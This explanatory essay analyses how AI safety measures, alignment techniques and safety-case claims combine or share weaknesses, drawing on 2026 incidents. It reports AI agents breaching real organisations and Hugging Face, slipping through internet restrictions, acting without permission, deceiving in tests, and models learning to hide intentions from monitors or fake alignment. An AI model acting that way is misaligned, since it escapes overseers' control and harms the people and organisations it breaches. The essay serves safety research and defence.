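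More attempts cannot make up for a bad benchmark. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of producing a method that works, and the benchmark has an 80 percent chance of measuring the right thing. If it measures the wrong thing, the method with the best score is useless. With 150 attempts, the chance of ending up with a method that works is 76 percent. Doubling the number of attempts raises that chance only to 80 percent. A researcher who instead made the benchmark 90 percent likely to measure the right thing would raise it to 86 percent with the original 150 attempts.

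## Do alignment methods depend on each other or back each other up?

A training method that passes a sound benchmark is only one of the measures that keep a deployed AI system safe. A fault in one measure can do more harm if the others depend on it than if they can take its place.

### Requirements and layers

A requirement is a condition without which the system is unsafe. The probabilities of meeting independent requirements multiply, as they do for O-ring tasks, so if each of five requirements holds with probability 0.9, the probability that all five hold is 0.59. A protective layer is a measure that can stop a failure on its own. If five independent layers each stop half of all failures, only 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, get through. If all five layers miss the same failures, half get through, the same as with one layer.

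Most real systems contain both dependencies and backups, because each layer has requirements of its own. A monitor works only if it has complete records of what the model did, it recognises the harmful action, and someone stops the model in time. If each condition is met 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, one monitor misses 27 percent of failures and three independent monitors together miss 2 percent. If all three read the same records, they miss 11 percent. Better records can bring this below 10 percent, but improving the rest of each monitor can't, because all three fail whenever the records are incomplete.

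Layers can also weaken each other. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of bad intentions. If developers penalise those signs during training, the model may learn to leave them out. Suppose this training reduces harmful attempts from 10 to 5 percent of tasks, but also reduces the share of attempts the monitor catches from 80 to 50 percent. Undetected attempts would then rise from 2 to 2.5 percent of tasks.

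### Seven techniques and their weaknesses

Developers often justify using several imperfect techniques as "defence in depth", meaning that when one fails, the others still offer protection. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this works only if the techniques fail in different circumstances.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making a model itself behave well:

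- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI system's judgements, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model with a less capable supervisor, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
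- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals to pursue in the world.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers use the results to train a stronger system.

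They then considered seven failure modes, defined as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Developers may be unwilling or unable to accept a technique's cost. AI abilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or several systems may collude. Training a model on a narrow bad habit may make it misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment). Judging a task may be hardly easier than doing it, which makes feedback unreliable. Finally, a model may behave well in training but generalise dangerously to new situations.

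The table gives their judgements, where "yes" means that a technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Extreme abilities | Pretence | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
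| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are also open to collusion, so on these judgements neither makes up for any of RLHF's weaknesses. Dung and Mai say the three overlap because they all fit the standard way of building language models, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text and developers then adjust its behaviour. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalisation.

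Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that relying on the current techniques is very risky. They recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, and on how models generalise from alignment training. They also suggest public funding for Scientist AI, because private companies are unlikely to accept its cost.

### How far to trust the comparison

The evidence for Dung and Mai's judgements varies widely in strength. Other researchers have observed emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF, but Dung and Mai infer that RLAIF has the same weakness because it works similarly. They mark debate as safe from pretence because of mathematical results that hold under idealised assumptions, although nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art general system. They call the whole analysis exploratory and uncertain.

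Some of the table's judgements also conflict with the paper's text. In the table, Dung and Mai judge that iterated amplification is not prone to pretence or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. They count extreme abilities as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but mark this as unclear in the table. For representation engineering, they call bad generalisation a key weakness in one passage, which matches the table, but say in another that the technique does not have it. These differences affect the paper's conclusions, because Dung and Mai favour iterated amplification partly for having few weaknesses, and following the text would double its count from two to four.

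The cost column differs from the others because a cheap technique can't cover for an expensive one in the way that a technique immune to collusion can cover for one that isn't. If nobody pays for Scientist AI, only RLHF remains, even though the two look like perfect backups because they have no weakness in common in the table. Dung and Mai also warn that techniques may be incompatible. Scientist AI needs a new way of training, and it is not yet clear whether developers could combine it with the usual one.

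Methods that share a weakness don't always fail together. RLHF may stop working once people can no longer judge a model's answers, while debate may fail only when models are more capable still and people can't follow the arguments either. Between those two points, debate could still back up RLHF. However, the table leaves out possible common causes of failure, such as a software error that switches off several techniques.

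Experiments could replace some of this judgement. Dung and Mai cite a study by Hubinger and colleagues in which RLHF, training on good examples and training on difficult cases did not remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even when used together. More studies could test several techniques on the same failures, separately and in combination. If a combination stops few more failures than the best single technique, the techniques probably miss the same ones.

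### How the claims in a safety case combine

A developer who relies on several protections has to show that together they are sufficient. One way to do this is with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them.

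*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

Suppose a safety case claims that a model won't try to escape from its test environment, that the environment would contain it if it tried, and that a monitor would stop it before it did any harm outside. Any one of these claims, if true, is enough to prevent harm outside the environment. But suppose the argument for the second claim needs three further claims to all be true: the security tests covered every way out, the testers were at least as capable as the model, and nobody has changed the environment since the tests. The table shows how much this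 difference matters if each claim has a probability of 0.8.

| Structure of the argument | Worst case | Claims independent | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims needed | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Any one claim enough | 0.80 | 0.992 | 1.00 |

If all the claims are necessary, the worst case is that they are false on different occasions, but if one is enough, the worst case is that they are all false together. Someone who knows nothing about how much these occasions overlap can rely only on the figures in the worst-case column. To give 99 percent confidence that five necessary claims are all true in the worst case, each needs a probability of 0.998.

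Arguments that look separate can also share evidence. A developer might argue that a system can't cause a catastrophe and that the controls would stop it anyway, and base both arguments on the same tests of the system's abilities. If the system performed below its true level on those tests, both arguments would fail.

A faulty research result can undermine the safety case for a system without making the system itself more dangerous. If auditors discover that a security test was invalid, the developer loses a reason for confidence, but the test environment is as secure as it was before. A faulty result becomes dangerous when people act on the unwarranted confidence it gives them.

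Numbers such as 0.8 are also hard to justify for AI, because developers replace models within months, while aircraft engineers can draw on decades of accident records. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the limits of existing safety cases for alignment from the perspective of safety assurance, the field that studies how to justify safety claims in high-risk industries. Until the methods improve, a probability for a whole safety case is probably most useful for finding the claim that contributes the most doubt.

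### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for their most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

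OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning and not to later use of the model. One recommendation is to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its intentions from monitors. This protects monitoring from a side effect of alignment training.

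*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜's Chinese report on the proposal, describes the internal reviews. A colleague from outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

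The automatic pause backs up the staff response, which otherwise has no backup. If monitors catch 90 percent of serious incidents and staff respond to 90 percent of alerts in time, the company stops 81 percent of incidents. An automatic pause that works for 95 percent of the alerts staff don't respond to in time raises this to almost 90 percent. After that, only better detection can raise the figure much further.

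Because any leader can veto a run, every leader must approve it, as in the hierarchies that Sah and Stiglitz described. This stops more unsafe runs, but also more safe ones. The extra vetoes are less useful when reviewers read the same document, because they may all miss the same error. The dissent report matters here because its author has to look for what the document leaves out.

OpenAI also wants to be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security gap, could invalidate the safety case. This is sensible if the problem undermines a claim the case can't do without. If it undermines only one of several separate supports, developers would first have to check whether the others are still sufficient. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but doesn't know whether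 it would be enough.

### Whether one setup error defeated sound precautions

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three models were involved, and a harmful software package from one of them ran on 15 systems.

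This kind of test measures how well a model can attack, so the model's usual refusal to attack can't serve as a layer of protection. Safety then depends largely on restricting the model to practice targets. If the setup is wrong, a model that follows the test instructions exactly can harm real organisations, unless it detects that a target is real and stops. The correct setup was therefore closer to a requirement than to one of several layers of protection.

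A single setup error doesn't show that the other precautions were sound. If a monitor checked the model's connections against the same mistaken settings, it shared the fault and wasn't a separate layer of protection, and if nobody monitored the connections, there was no second layer at all. One error defeated sound precautions only if Anthropic had protections that worked well in correctly configured tests and failed because of this mistake. Three breaches by several models make a momentary slip a less likely explanation, although a single faulty template could have affected many tests. Judging how reliable the process was would also require knowing how many similar evaluations ran safely.

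OpenAI also had a serious incident that month, when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from it that developers should not rely only on sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they run models. OpenAI said in August that before the incident it had focused its monitoring on training its most advanced models and using them internally, which it considered the riskiest work. By November it monitored most other uses too, trained these models without live internet access, and placed sandboxes inside virtual machines and a closed network.

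These barriers give several layers of protection only if a way through one doesn't also lead through the next. A configuration tool that controls all of them could make them all fail at once. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the whole system, which is a better check than testing each barrier alone because it can reveal weaknesses the barriers share.

### Can developers repair a system after it fails?

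Multiplying probabilities across releases makes sense if a single failure is final. Suppose each new release has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure. If no failure can be repaired, the chance of 70 releases without one is less than 0.1 percent. If developers can repair the damage but learn nothing, they can expect seven failures in those 70 releases. If they halve the risk after every failure, the third failure comes after 70 releases on average.

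Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system may leave no chance of repair. Dung and Mai describe one way this could happen. A system might pretend to be aligned so that people deploy it or make it more capable, and cause catastrophic harm only once they can no longer prevent it. Developers could learn nothing from its good record about how it behaves when it has the power to resist them.

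The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in a 2025 essay that safety improves through many partial measures and through experience. On this view, early failures are warnings that help developers protect later systems. No single measure has to be perfect if others limit the damage and people have time to respond.

Some events of 2026 fit Barak's view. In July, OpenAI reported that a model for long tasks had taken misaligned actions that the company's existing tests missed. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that could interrupt the model, and replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI restored access after judging that all the ones they missed were of low severity. But a replay mainly shows that a safeguard works on failures people already know about. A stronger test would use failures discovered only after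 the safeguard is finished.

OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for both sides. According to Zvi, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and more inclined to go ahead without permission. Everything the company had learned had not prevented this. But the tests revealed the problem before the public had access, and OpenAI hopes to train better models from the same base. About a week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. Containment had also failed in July, but this time the consequences were apparently minor.

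All of these failures were recoverable, as both views predict for present systems. The two views differ on what share of failures in more capable systems would be irrecoverable. A developer who has three failures has a 97 percent chance of avoiding an irrecoverable one if that share is one in a hundred, but only a 30 percent chance if it is one in three.

Evidence that would favour Barak's view includes:

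- Mild versions of a failure reliably appear before severe ones.
- Safeguards stop kinds of failure that their designers did not have in mind.
- Repairs made for one model still work on much more capable models.
- People can still shut a system down after it has begun to misbehave.

Yudkowsky's view would gain support if models that passed every test changed their behaviour once they had more access, or if abilities jumped so far between two models that the old safeguards became useless. It would also gain support if irreversible damage started to follow the first sign of a failure too quickly for people to respond.

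OpenAI has relied on repair so far, but it also worries that repair may become impossible past some point. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that in November the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the limits could rise as safeguards improve. Developers could still learn from experience, as long as each step is small enough that a mistake would be survivable. They would also have to recognise a dangerous step before taking it, which sudden jumps in ability would make difficult.

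Dung and Mai also suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method designed to avoid this. A reserve method doesn't have to work alongside the current one, but it helps only if someone notices the problem while developers can still switch.

### The value of one research result

The value of a better method depends on what the rest of the system already does. The table shows the effect of improving one part in each of three five-part systems.

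| System and improvement | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers: one stops 90% of failures instead of 50% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Layers with the same blind spots: one stops 90% instead of 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Requirements that each hold with probability 0.9: one becomes certain | 41% | 34% |

The same improvement to a layer lowers the failure rate by 2.5 percentage points in the first system and by 40 in the second, because the second system's other layers miss the cases that the improved layer now catches. If the improved layer only caught more of the cases that the other layers already stop, the second system would be no safer.

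This supports Dung and Mai's advice to favour techniques with different weaknesses, even if those techniques fail more often. Suppose existing protections let through 10 percent of failures. Adding a method that misses only 5 percent, all of which the existing protections also miss, lowers the combined rate to 5 percent. Adding a method that misses 30 percent, but independently of the existing protections, lowers it to 3 percent. The first method would score better on a benchmark that tested each method alone, even though adding the second would prevent more failures.

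A result can also be valuable without improving any method. If researchers show that five supposedly independent layers miss the same failures, a developer who expected 3 percent of failures to get through learns that the true figure is 50 percent. The developer can then delay the system's release or look for a different kind of protection, even though the finding itself doesn't make the system safer.

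The failure of one system does not destroy the research behind it. If one company misconfigures a good monitoring method and disables it, the method still works wherever people set it up properly, and the company can use it again after fixing the mistake. An O-ring that fails in flight destroys the whole shuttle, but many systems can use the same research finding, and its total value depends on all of them.
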